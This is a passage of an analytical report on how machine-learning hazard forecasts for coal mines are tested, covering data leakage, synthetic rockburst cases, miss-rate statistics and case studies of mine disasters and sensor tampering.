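The false alarm figure is more reliable. The 29-day test contained 8,352 five-minute steps. If each of the 14 false steps was a separate alarm, GasNet gave about one false alarm every two days, which a control room could cope with. The number of separate alarms was probably lower, because successive scores share 99 of their 100 steps, so high scores tend to come in runs. Some of the 14 may not have been false, since the labels left out at least one real disturbance, the ventilation problem of 25 April.

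The way the researchers chose GasNet's settings is a stronger reason for doubt. They compared five window lengths, three sampling intervals and three alarm limits, and the main results use the best-performing value of each. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this multi-test leakage, the repeated use of test data to make decisions about a model. The researchers calculated each alarm limit from the training scores alone, but they judged the three candidates by their results on the labelled events. With only eight intervals, a setting can easily come out best by chance.

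The AAIA'16 tremor competition gives some idea of how large this effect can be. Teams could see their scores on about a quarter of the test data while they refined their models. In the third of six phases, they submitted 1,377 entries, and Janusz and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.868 on the visible data and 0.831 on the hidden data. Part of the gap may reflect differences between sites, because the visible data came from only four.

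### How many events it takes to establish a miss rate

Eight detections out of eight do not establish a recall of 100 percent. If a model's true recall is R and the events are independent, the chance that it catches all n events is Rⁿ. The lowest recall that would still produce a perfect result 5 percent of the time is

R = 0.05^(1/n)

GasNet detected all eight events in its test, which gives a one-sided 95 percent lower bound of 69 percent on its detection rate. A model that misses almost a third of events would still have about a 5 percent chance of achieving the same result.

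Even that bound is generous, because the eight intervals began on only four dates, and four of the eight began on 10 May. If each day's events came from a single disturbance, the test had only four independent events, and the bound drops to 47 percent.

Showing that a miss rate is low takes much larger samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, a model must catch all of at least 299 events, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If the model misses one event, the required number rises to 473. A miss rate below 0.1 percent requires 2,995 events without a miss.

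The time needed to collect 299 events depends on the hazard. The Polish methane records contain 784 exceedances in 15 weeks, so a mine like that could collect 299 in just under six weeks. At the rate of labelled events in the GasNet test, it would take about three years. A mine with one rockburst a year would need about 300 years. Combining data from many mines would take less time, but the combined figure describes a particular mine only if the model works about equally well in all of them.

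### A methane test without quiet periods

Li and colleagues had far more events, but they tested their methane risk score only in periods they already knew contained an exceedance. Each period covers the 600 seconds before the event, the event itself and the 180 seconds after it. The published warning rate does not count alarms outside these periods. A continuous alarm would therefore have had a warning rate close to 100 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the risk score.

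The researchers also report that their score beat every rival method by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). This shows that the score gave timely warnings in more windows, but a more sensitive alarm could pass the same test by sounding more often. According to the significance test, the score succeeded in 44 windows where the Shewhart chart failed, and the reverse never happened, so their totals should differ by 44. The published warning rates imply a difference of only about 34.

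Li and colleagues state that warning and alarm states together took up 2.36 percent of the time, and conclude that the system does not stay continuously on alert. This would be reassuring about false alarms if it were a share of the whole 15-week record, but the arithmetic suggests it is not. Dividing average duration by share of time gives about 1,430 seconds for warnings (31.8 seconds and 2.23 percent) and about 1,460 seconds for alarms (1.9 seconds and 0.13 percent).

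Both results are about 24 minutes, close to the average event window of about 22 minutes. The simplest explanation is that the system spent an average of 31.8 seconds of each window in the warning state and 1.9 seconds in the alarm state. If so, the 2.36 percent covers only periods around exceedances, not quiet shifts.

The 2.36 percent figure probably also leaves out much of the time when the risk score was high. Li and colleagues divided each event into four stages and found that the high-risk stage, with a score of at least 0.55, lasted longest. The longest of four stages must take up at least a quarter of the total time, which is far more than 2.36 percent.

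The median lead time for the 92 effective warnings at one sensor, MM263, was 600 seconds, exactly the length of the period the researchers examined before each event. Li and colleagues note that lead times could exceed 600 seconds, because another sensor's exceedance could start the event before methane at MM263 reached the limit. This explains why the mean was 661 seconds, but not why the median was exactly 600.

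A likely reason is that the score was already high when many of the windows opened. Changing the score limits barely changed the median lead time, which was 604 seconds with a lower pair, starting at 0.20, and 589 seconds with a higher pair, starting at 0.40. If the score had usually climbed gradually before an exceedance, it should have passed 0.20 well before 0.40, and the two medians should have been further apart. The crude rate-of-change method, which gave effective warnings at MM263 in only about 25 windows, also had a median lead time of 600 seconds.

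If the score was already high ten minutes before many exceedances, it may have been high for hours, which could mean either a very early warning or an alarm that is nearly always on. Anyone could check this with the public Polish records by calculating the score for several thousand randomly chosen ten-minute periods with no exceedance nearby. The 84.8 percent would be impressive if the score gave a warning in 2 percent of those periods, but if it gave one in 80 percent, it would hardly distinguish danger from normal work.

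### Leakage from random splits

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue of 294 papers with documented leakage across 17 fields.

Sensor data is especially prone to leakage between training and test sets because neighbouring records are nearly identical. In the AAIA'16 training data, each record covers 24 hours and the next starts an hour later, so they share 23 hours of readings. Their labels also overlap, since each depends on tremors in the following eight hours. If a researcher randomly assigns the records to ten groups, tests on one and trains on the other nine, 99 percent of the test records will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The model can then do well by matching a test record to its neighbour and repeating the neighbour's label.

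Bogucki and colleagues got much higher scores from random splits than from the competition's leaderboard, so they also tried two other kinds of test. One left out a whole working site. The other trained on the first 70 percent of a site's record and tested on the rest. For this second test, they removed 32 records at the boundary, one for each hour of the 24-hour input and the eight-hour forecast, so that no training record shared readings or outcomes with a test record.

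Small amounts of information can leak even when the split is chronological. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a paper on bearing faults, warns against using the entire data set to calculate averages for scaling or to fill in missing values. In a mine, a methane average that included next month's readings would give the model some information about them. Mao and colleagues avoided this by scaling with the training data alone.

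### Synthetic rockbursts in a test set

Rockburst studies often have too few severe cases, so researchers create synthetic ones. The usual method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), picks a rare case a and a similar one b, and creates a new case between them:

x = a + w(b − a)

where w is a random number between 0 and 1. If a has a rock stress of 80 megapascals, b has 100 and w is 0.5, the synthetic case has 90. This can help a model learn, provided the researchers set the test cases aside first. If they create synthetic cases before splitting the data, the case at 90 may end up in the test set while its "parents" at 80 and 100 are in the training set. The model then only has to interpolate between cases it has seen.

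The published counts show that the test set in *Ensemble stacking rockburst prediction model based on Yeo–Johnson, K-means SMOTE* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2022) included synthetic cases. The study collected 275 real cases and used a quarter of its data for testing, which would be 69 cases if all the data were real. Yet one model classified 98 test cases correctly with an accuracy of 83.05 percent, which implies a test set of 118. The full dataset therefore had about 470 cases, roughly 200 of them synthetic. The test set included 29 strong rockbursts, although the study had collected only 33 real ones.

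The table gives the average recall of 13 algorithms on the test data, before and after the researchers transformed and balanced the data.

| Rockburst grade | Real cases | Recall on original data | Recall after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 67% | 92% |
| Weak | 74 | 47% | 66% |
| Moderate | 117 | 71% | 71% |
| Strong | 33 | 40% | 79% |

The grades with the fewest real cases received the most synthetic ones, and their recall rose the most. Moderate rockbursts, already the most common grade, needed no synthetic cases and showed no improvement. Balancing can help a model recognise rare grades, so leakage may not account for the whole increase, but the test can't separate the two effects. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to better data structure and don't mention leakage.

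In *Risk assessment of rockburst using SMOTE oversampling and integration algorithms*, Wang and Dong (2024) also applied SMOTE to their 301 rockburst cases before building their models. Any study that adds synthetic cases should state how many of its test cases were real. Splitting the data first and adding synthetic cases only to the training set keeps them out of the test set.

### Concept drift and tests at other mines

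Even a test without leakage may not predict next year's performance well, because the relationship between readings and hazard can change over time, which is called concept drift. In the AAIA'16 data, 2.3 percent of the training records had a warning label, compared with 5.1 percent of the later test records. A model whose probabilities matched the training data could therefore have understated the danger by about half. GasNet's test covered only the four weeks after training, at the same longwall face, so it couldn't detect slower changes.

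Moving a model to another mine is a harder test, and the results vary greatly. Qin and colleagues' network for timing seismic waves did very well at two new mines but had an F1 score of only 23.1 percent at a third. The average of the three scores, 72 percent, is not close to the score at any of those mines. Bogucki and colleagues' results varied almost as much between the working sites left out of training. Neither GasNet nor Li and colleagues' risk score has results from a second mine.

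A useful transfer test would have two stages. First, researchers would install the model at a new mine without changing its weights or alarm limit, and count false alarms and misses. Then they would use a few weeks of local data to adjust the alarm limit or retrain the model, and count again on later data. Comparing the two counts would show how much local data a mine needs before it can rely on the model. A study that reports only the second count doesn't show how well the model would protect the mine during those first weeks.

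Training on data from many mines might produce a model that transfers better, but operators may not want to share their records. Federated training is one proposed answer. Each mine trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's weights to a central server, which combines them:

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α_K w_K

where w_k holds the weights from mine k and α_k is that mine's share of influence. The server sends the combined model back, and the process repeats.

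*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (Elmahallawy, Madria and Frimpong, 2025) presents FedMining, a federated learning system that also encrypts the model weights. It was tested with 12 monitoring stations and 138,004 labelled images of subjects including miners, helmets and large lumps of coal. In the hardest test, each station had images from only one of the six categories, and the combined model still correctly identified at least 84 percent of each category.

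This is evidence that federated training can work with very uneven data, but FedMining's test included no gas, temperature or rock-movement data. A helmet looks much the same in every mine, while the same methane reading may be routine at one longwall and a bad sign at another. FedMining's formula also gives more influence to stations that have more data and take part more often, so a small mine that had just joined would hardly affect the model and would still need its own test.

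### Why an exceedance is not an explosion

Most of the methane studies measure how well a model predicts exceedances, which researchers use as a proxy because explosions are too rare. At the rate in the Polish records, a face would have about 2,700 exceedances a year. If it had one explosion a century (an invented figure), only one exceedance in 270,000 would lead to an explosion. A model could therefore predict 99.9 percent of exceedances and still miss the one that led to the explosion.

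The dangerous cases may also differ from the routine ones. Heavy cutting causes many brief exceedances that the ventilation soon clears. An explosive mixture may instead build up after a fan fails or where no sensor can detect it, and a model trained on routine exceedances has few or no examples of such conditions. Preventing exceedances should still reduce the risk of an explosion because it leaves less gas to ignite, but a model's recall for exceedances doesn't measure that reduction.

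Other proxies, such as the seismic energy limit in the AAIA'16 competition, have similar weaknesses. Some of GasNet's labelled events mark actions by engineers, such as drilling extra drainage holes, rather than changes in the gas, so a more cautious engineer would have drilled more often and produced more "abnormal" intervals from the same readings.

### Why successful prevention hides correct alarms

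Once a crew acts on a model's alarms, the mine's log no longer shows which alarms were right. Suppose a model gives 100 alarms, and an exceedance would have followed 60 of them. The crew slows the shearer after every alarm and prevents 50 of the 60 exceedances. The log then shows 10 alarms followed by an exceedance and 90 followed by none, so the model's precision appears to be 10 percent instead of 60. A supplier could also claim that all 90 of those alarms prevented an exceedance, and nobody could disprove this from the log.

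The same problem affects old sensor records, because crews were already responding to threshold alarms and rising trend lines when the data were recorded. A model may have correctly detected a dangerous build-up that an operator stopped by increasing the airflow.

A silent trial avoids much of this. The model runs on live data, but nobody underground sees its output, and the ordinary threshold alarms stay active. After a few weeks, researchers compare the model's warnings with what happened. This is reasonable for methane exceedances, because the existing power cut already handles them. It would be much harder to justify for roof falls, because researchers might have to withhold a strong warning from people working below.

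A mine could also measure the benefit directly by choosing at random which shifts receive forecasts, which would avoid having to judge whether each alarm was right. If 300 exceedances occurred in shifts without forecasts and 240 in an equal number of shifts with them, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, provided the exceedances were independent.

### Continuous records and staged hazards

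A continuous record includes everything a control room has to deal with, such as calibration, passing vehicles, power failures and long quiet shifts. It is the only direct way to measure false alarms per day, but it may not contain any serious events. For example, the trial of a fire-detecting neural network at the Cumberland mine couldn't measure misses because there was no real fire. Earlier tests at an experimental mine included fires but lacked months of ordinary traffic.

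Researchers can create more hazards by staging or simulating them. Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues did this in *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (2026) for a system that uses laser scans and cameras to find hazards such as workers too close to machinery. They created 115 hazard scenarios from real tunnel scans, deliberately placed objects and a simulated longwall. Fixed rules covered 57 percent of the scenarios. Adding a language model that interpreted the scene raised this to 76 percent, and giving it access to records of past hazards raised it to 93 percent.

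These figures fairly compare the three versions on the same scenarios, but they are a weaker guide to performance in a mine because designers can stage only the hazards they think of. Coverage also does not measure how often the system would warn a crew that was working safely. More sensitive reasoning could increase both coverage and false alarms.

Researchers can enlarge a small sample by adding thousands of artificial gas peaks, with chosen sizes and timing, to a methane record, but a miss rate measured on these peaks may not hold for real gas. If every peak has the same smooth shape, the model may learn to detect that shape. Real gas also changes readings at several sensors, with delays that depend on the airflow, and an artificial peak at one sensor doesn't reproduce this.

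A sound evaluation would test the same model, with the same alarm limit, on both a continuous sensor record and staged events. Researchers would count false alarms per day on the continuous record and use the staged events to measure misses for hazards that occur too rarely in the record. If the limit could change between tests, they could report the false-alarm rate from a setting that rarely raises alarms alongside the miss rate from a more sensitive one.

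### The main studies compared

GasNet's is the only test in the table with both a false alarm rate and a count of misses from the same continuous period. Where a study gives only an AUC, readers cannot calculate either figure.

| Study | Events tested | Test period | False alarms per day | Misses | Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, GasNet | 8 labelled intervals | 29 days, continuous | At most 0.5 | 0 of 8, after point adjustment | 1 |
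| Li and colleagues, methane risk score | 599 event windows | Windows taken from 15 weeks | Not measured | 91 of 599 late or absent | 1 |
| Zagorecki, methane forecast | Number not given | Separate period, records in random order | Not given (AUC only) | Not given | 1 |
| Bogucki and colleagues, tremor forecast | About 196 dangerous periods in 3,860 records | Selected records from nearly 16 months | Not given (AUC only) | Not given | Several (21 working sites) |
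| Franks and colleagues, fire network | No real fires | 21 months, with malfunctions | No overall rate | Impossible to measure | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues, rockburst grades | 118 cases, many synthetic | None, past cases only | Impossible to calculate | 21% of strong rockbursts, average of 13 algorithms | Cases from many projects |
| Ranasinghe and colleagues, scene monitoring | 115 staged or simulated hazards | None, separate scenarios | Not measured | 7% | No continuous mine trial |

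## What happened in working mines

Mines in China and Poland have software that does more than sound an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold. Public accounts describe what these systems do in far more detail than how often they are right. Accidents and enforcement cases are better documented. In several, people already had a warning or had disabled the sensor that should have warned them.

### Deployed systems in China and Poland

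*AI+煤矿，一线大家谈* (每日新闻摘录, June 2026) contains statements by managers and engineers at several Chinese coal mines. All the performance claims in it come from the mine operators.

The manager of the Xinglongzhuang mine in Shandong says it has 512 AI monitoring channels across 14 areas of work, including cutting, tunnelling, transport and ventilation. They use a mining version of Pangu, Huawei's family of large AI models. The system mainly analyses camera images and only issues warnings. Staff then check the location and later trace the cause. The Xinqiao mine has 26 detection algorithms for problems such as coal piling up and faults in winch operation.

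An executive at the Xinjing mine says that a platform analyses gas data to adjust the order of work and prevent abnormal releases. The mine also has an automatic alarm and shutdown for equipment whose readings exceed a limit. This could be an ordinary threshold trip connected to a new platform, so it is weak evidence that a learned model stops any machinery.

None of these managers gives a count of alarms, confirmed hazards or missed events. Xinqiao's manager says that rule violations have kept falling, but gives no figures and no comparison with a mine that lacks the system. An engineer at Huayang Group's No. 2 mine says that the core algorithms perform poorly in complex conditions and are prone to false and missed alarms. A statement under the name of Xinjing's chief engineer makes the same point in almost identical words, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Xinglongzhuang's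 chief engineer also says that models still adapt poorly to complicated geology.

Researchers in Poland developed DISESOR, a decision-support system that combines data from a mine's separate methane, seismic and machinery monitoring systems. During tests, they loaded it with 800 million measurements, about 0.5 percent of which had missing values. Its database can mark a reading as an alarm, a calibration or a breakdown, so a forecasting model could leave out calibration peaks without guessing which they are.

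DISESOR's prediction module updates its models as new readings arrive and compares their accuracy with limits the user sets. If a forecast meets them, the system treats it as a "soft sensor", a calculated value that a dispatcher can view beside the real readings, so the system's role is advisory. Its designers present methane forecasting mainly as a way to avoid emergency power cuts.

The accuracy check is a sensible safeguard, but it works poorly if the user chooses average error, which can be low even when a model misses sudden rises. The 800 million measurements show that DISESOR can handle a mine's data, but not whether its warnings are reliable. The 21-month fire-sensor trial at the Cumberland mine in Pennsylvania is more informative, despite its malfunctions, because the researchers counted the alarms and investigated their causes.

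### The Yangjiazhai case

Yangjiazhai is a small coal mine in Liupanshui, in the south-western Chinese province of Guizhou, with an area of about 0.72 square kilometres and a known risk of outbursts. At 10:36 pm on 9 May 2026, a methane sensor at one of its longwall faces triggered an alarm, with readings peaking at 1.75 percent. CCTV News (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, describes what followed.

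The Guizhou bureau of the National Mine Safety Administration receives the mine's readings in real time. Its staff noticed the alarm, told the mine to withdraw its workers and went there to investigate. The area had four methane sensors, T0 to T3, but only T3 had given an alarm.

Investigators found that the mine had tampered with the other three. The local police said the manager on duty had told an employee to move the sensors for the sake of the mine's profits. The employee put T1 under the outlet of a compressed-air pipe and turned on the air, which blew the methane away, so the sensor read close to zero. T0 and T2 were also out of position. When staff saw that T3 had detected the gas, they disconnected it as well.

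The gas came from a cavity left by earlier mining. The mine had started unreported work and broken into the cavity, releasing water that brought methane with it. The rules required a geophysical survey, which sends signals into the ground to look for water and could have found the danger in advance, but the mine had not carried one out. An official at the Guizhou bureau said the motive for tampering with the sensors was to avoid having to stop production and withdraw workers.

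Two government inspectors were responsible for supervising the mine. Local rules required them to check the gas-monitoring and video systems every day, and a large screen in the mine's duty room showed both live. The inspectors said they had noticed nothing unusual in the methane data, but CCTV News reports that the curves were clearly abnormal. A deputy head of the district energy bureau, which employed the inspectors, blamed their skills, working methods and attitude.

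The authorities closed the mine for five days and fined it 1.65 million yuan. A court sentenced the two people who had ordered and carried out the tampering to seven and six months in prison. The inspectors and other officials received penalties including suspension and demotion.

### What software could have caught at Yangjiazhai

A threshold alarm caught the 1.75 percent concentration because it was well above the 1.0 percent limit. The regulators did not need a forecast to know that the crew should leave. Software could have added a warning that the other three readings were false.

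The evidence was the disagreement between the sensors. Suppose T1 was downwind of T3 and read 0.1 percent when T3 read 1.75 percent. CCTV News gives neither the sensors' order along the airway nor T1's exact reading. For dilution alone to explain the difference, the airflow would have had to increase about 17-fold between the two sensors. An airflow meter could have ruled out such an increase. Methods that find displaced sensors by comparing neighbours would suit this case well, especially as three sensors changed and one did not.

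Some hazard models would have missed the tampering. Li and colleagues' risk score ignores unusually low methane readings, so moving T1 into fresh air would have lowered the score. GasNet counts errors in either direction, so its score could have risen, but averaging over more than eight hours would have delayed any warning.

The delay matters because CCTV News indicates that the mine interfered with the sensors as soon as the gas exceeded the limit, which left software perhaps a few minutes to be useful. If the mine had moved the sensors weeks earlier, a simple check on the day of the move could still have found the sudden change, but a model trained only on data from after the move might have learned that near-zero methane was normal at T1.

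No software could have recovered the true methane concentration at the three displaced sensors. Software could have estimated it from T3, but with a large error, because the gas came from an unusual source. Finding the flooded cavity before the mine broke into it required the survey, and a methane model could not have replaced it.

A province that wanted to run such checks would also have to deal with false alarms. Liupanshui has 101 coal mines in normal production. Suppose each had 40 methane sensors and the software wrongly flagged each sensor once every 100 days. The city would get about 40 false alarms a day. Spread over the mines, that is one every two and a half days at each, which two inspectors could handle. A small central office might not. (The 40 sensors and the 100 days are invented.)

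### Forged tests and missing readings

The Tailin mine, near Yangjiazhai, also had bad safety data. After methane exceeded the limit there in May 2023, investigators found a broken portable methane detector that had just passed its inspection. It gave a high reading even on the surface. They traced the certificate to a company that had no testing licence and had used another firm's credentials. According to CCTV News, the company invented more than 10,000 test reports over three years for 37 of the city's 101 producing mines, without testing the instruments.

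The forged certificates were a common-cause failure on a large scale. Two methane detectors at the same mine appear to protect it independently, but both could be faulty if the same company forged their certificates. Software that rated a sensor's reliability by the date of its last test would have rated these instruments most reliable just after a test that never took place. Comparing neighbouring sensors could find one bad instrument among several good ones, but works poorly if many are bad.

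Records of fire gases can also be false. According to a notice from Guangde's emergency management bureau (2025), a coal mine's chief engineer signed gas-analysis reports for 20 and 21 April 2023, but the mine's system for analysing gas drawn through tubes had analysed no samples on either day, and its data ended on 28 March. A model that estimated coal temperature from the signed reports would have used invented readings. A program that only compared the reports' dates with the dates in the system's data could have exposed the fraud.

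Officials checking data remotely have also found missing readings, though sometimes late. In September 2025, officials in the city of Xianyang noticed abnormal fluctuations in a mine's methane data and a badly aimed camera. According to 陕西省应急管理厅, the emergency management department of Shaanxi province, they then found that the face had no gas readings for nearly six hours on 28 August. The mine had been changing the ventilation and moving sensors, and had not taken the manual measurements that the rules require during such a gap. The officials found the gap at least four days after it occurred, whereas an automatic check could have reported it within minutes.

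### Liushenyu

At 7:29 pm on 22 May 2026, gas exploded in the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi. The official count in early June was 82 dead, two missing and 128 injured, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, set up an investigation team led by the Ministry of Emergency Management. 新京报's *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026) reports that the team held its first full meeting on 27 May.

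The early findings mostly concern concealment. Chen and Woo reported them for Reuters on 26 May, relaying an account from the state news agency Xinhua. According to that account, the mine kept two sets of plans and two surveillance systems, with one of each to show inspectors. It hid some tunnels behind fake doors made of wire mesh and plastic sacks sprayed with mortar. The official log listed 124 people underground, but 247 were working there. Xinhua named the hidden tunnels, the false plans and the unregistered miners, who carried no location trackers, as contributing factors in the explosion. Its cause was still under investigation.

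China's state radio gave the most specific account of gas monitoring, reporting that the mine had avoided installing monitoring equipment in order to evade supervision. Official statements reported in the news between May and July do not establish what any methane sensor read before the blast, whether an alarm sounded, or what ignited the gas, so it is too early to say whether a forecast could have prevented the explosion.

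The National Mine Safety Administration had put the mine on a list of disaster-prone coal mines in 2024 (ABC News, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*, 2026). Regulators fined the mine in 2025 after finding concealed working faces, and Xinhua says the mine continued illegal production. By 19 July, six people from the administration's Shanxi bureau were under investigation (吴, *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查*, 2026). These disciplinary investigations do not establish how the gas monitoring worked.

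A model can't forecast methane in a tunnel that has no sensors and doesn't appear on the plans, but the gas may be detectable elsewhere. In an invented example, the main return airway carries 100 cubic metres of air per second at 0.60 percent methane, or 0.60 cubic metres of methane per second. If all the declared sources together account for 0.40 cubic metres per second, the remaining 0.20 has no declared source. It might come from an old goaf or a hidden face, and the discrepancy would justify an inspection.

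An operator with a second surveillance system could falsify the return-airway reading too. Records from outside the mine, such as electricity use or coal shipments, would be harder to manipulate. Tip-offs may work better than either of these checks. After the explosion, one Shanxi county offered rewards of up to 2 million yuan for reports of hidden working faces and 500,000 yuan for reports of falsified monitoring systems, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026).

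### Pike River

An explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men on 19 November 2010. Two others escaped. A royal commission reported in 2012 that it could not determine exactly what had ignited the methane.

The mine had few fixed methane sensors that sent readings to the surface, and one in the ventilation shaft had been out of order for weeks. It also had no tube system for drawing gas samples to the surface. The commission found that workers had sometimes bypassed safety devices on machinery to keep working when methane was present.

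Even so, in the last 48 days before the explosion, people underground made 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels, an average of one report a day. The commission concluded that the company did not heed these warnings and had pushed for coal production before the mine was ready.

More fixed sensors could have shown where the gas was accumulating, and a model might then have forecast some of the peaks. Software as simple as a spreadsheet could also have counted the shift reports and shown managers the pattern. Neither would have added much to a written report that the air had reached an explosive concentration. At that point the mine needed better ventilation and a decision to stop work.

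### Upper Big Branch

The explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners. MSHA concluded in 2011 that the longwall shearer had ignited a small amount of methane near the return end of the face. The shearer's worn cutting picks left a hot streak on the rock, and some of the water sprays that should have cooled it were missing. The burning gas then set off coal dust, which carried the explosion through the mine because the operator had not spread enough rock dust.

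Methane was only the first factor in this sequence. Methane sensors can't detect whether the dust on a tunnel floor will explode or whether a spray nozzle is missing. Water pressure and flow sensors could help detect a missing nozzle, but a simple limit on their readings might be enough, without machine learning. A crew can check the picks and the dust directly.

MSHA also found that the operator's staff had recorded some hazards in an internal production and maintenance book but left them out of the official examination record. A model trained on the official record would have learned to classify those dangerous conditions as normal.

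The mine's owner, Massey Energy, disputed MSHA's account, arguing that a sudden, massive flow of natural gas from a crack in the floor had overwhelmed otherwise adequate precautions. If so, a model would have needed to detect some precursor of the inflow, and the methane readings might have given almost no lead time. If MSHA was right, a forecast of methane at the return end could perhaps have stopped the shearer before it struck a spark. Of these disasters, this one offers the best case for a model, but only with a sensor close enough to detect a small pocket of gas. Repairing the sprays and spreading rock dust would have protected the crew without any forecast.

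### Grosvenor

On 6 May 2020, methane ignited at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland, Australia, and severely burned five miners. A board of inquiry reported in 2021 that the ignition probably began with heating linked to a polyurethane resin, which crews had pumped into broken ground to strengthen it.

In about two months of production, sensors on the same longwall had already recorded 14 methane exceedances, each at 2.5 percent or more and serious enough for the mine to report to the regulator. The board found that, at the rate the mine was producing, the coal released more gas than the drainage system could handle, and that workers had repeatedly faced an unacceptable level of risk.

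A forecasting model could have let the crew slow the shearer before some of the 14 exceedances, which might have reduced the danger at the face. It might also have hidden a larger problem, because the exceedances were evidence that the drainage system was inadequate. If a model had helped the mine keep the reading at 2.4 percent each time, the mine would have sent no reports to the regulator, even though the goaf would have held nearly as much gas.

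A model could be more useful here if it compared the gas released per tonne of coal with the drainage system's capacity. It could then show, days or weeks ahead, that the planned rate of production was too high. Engineers can make that calculation without machine learning, and the mine would still have to reduce output.

Detecting the ignition source was a different problem. Small hot spots are usually hard to detect from diluted gas, and the training data for a model of slow coal heating might include few examples of heat from a chemical resin.

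### Would a better model have helped?

The table sorts the five cases by the point at which the warning failed. The last column is a judgement based on the official accounts, and the entry for Liushenyu could change when investigators establish the cause.

| Mine | Where warning failed | Would a better model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Yangjiazhai | Sensors moved, abnormal curves ignored on site | Partly, by exposing the tampering |
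| Liushenyu | Hidden tunnels and, according to state radio, missing gas monitors | Probably not without independent data |
| Pike River | Too few working sensors, repeated reports not acted on | Little |
| Upper Big Branch | Poor examinations, hazards missing from official records | Perhaps, if a sensor had been close to the gas |
| Grosvenor | Repeated exceedances, but production continued | Little, unless it led to lower output |

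None of the five official accounts gives an alarm limit that was set too high as the main cause. At Pike River and Grosvenor, the main failure was in the response. At Yangjiazhai and Liushenyu, people had an incentive to hide the data from the regulator. A more accurate forecast does not remove that incentive, and it may give a dishonest manager more time to move the sensors.

Early warnings, however, give mines more time to act, and slowing the shearer costs less than losing power or withdrawing the crew. The motive for tampering at Yangjiazhai was the cost of stopping, so mines would have less reason to interfere with their sensors if forecasts made most stops unnecessary. Fewer nuisance alarms could also make crews more willing to respond to real ones.

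The table also understates what early warnings can do, because it covers only disasters and commissions don't investigate accidents that crews prevented. It can't show how many accidents better models might prevent at mines that respond properly to alarms.

The argument is convincing for routine gas build-ups, where ten minutes' warning is enough to change the outcome and the crew is willing to act, but it is much weaker for these five mines. Pike River had 48 days of dangerous readings and Grosvenor had 14 reportable exceedances on one longwall, so managers there already had far more time than any methane forecast could have given them. At Yangjiazhai, the gas came from a cavity that the mine had failed to look for, so earlier methane readings might not have shown it.

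Who receives a warning may matter more than how early it comes. The alarm at Yangjiazhai worked because it reached an office that did not profit from the mine's output. A model that checks sensors for tampering should also send its results outside the mine, because the duty manager who would otherwise receive them may have ordered the tampering.
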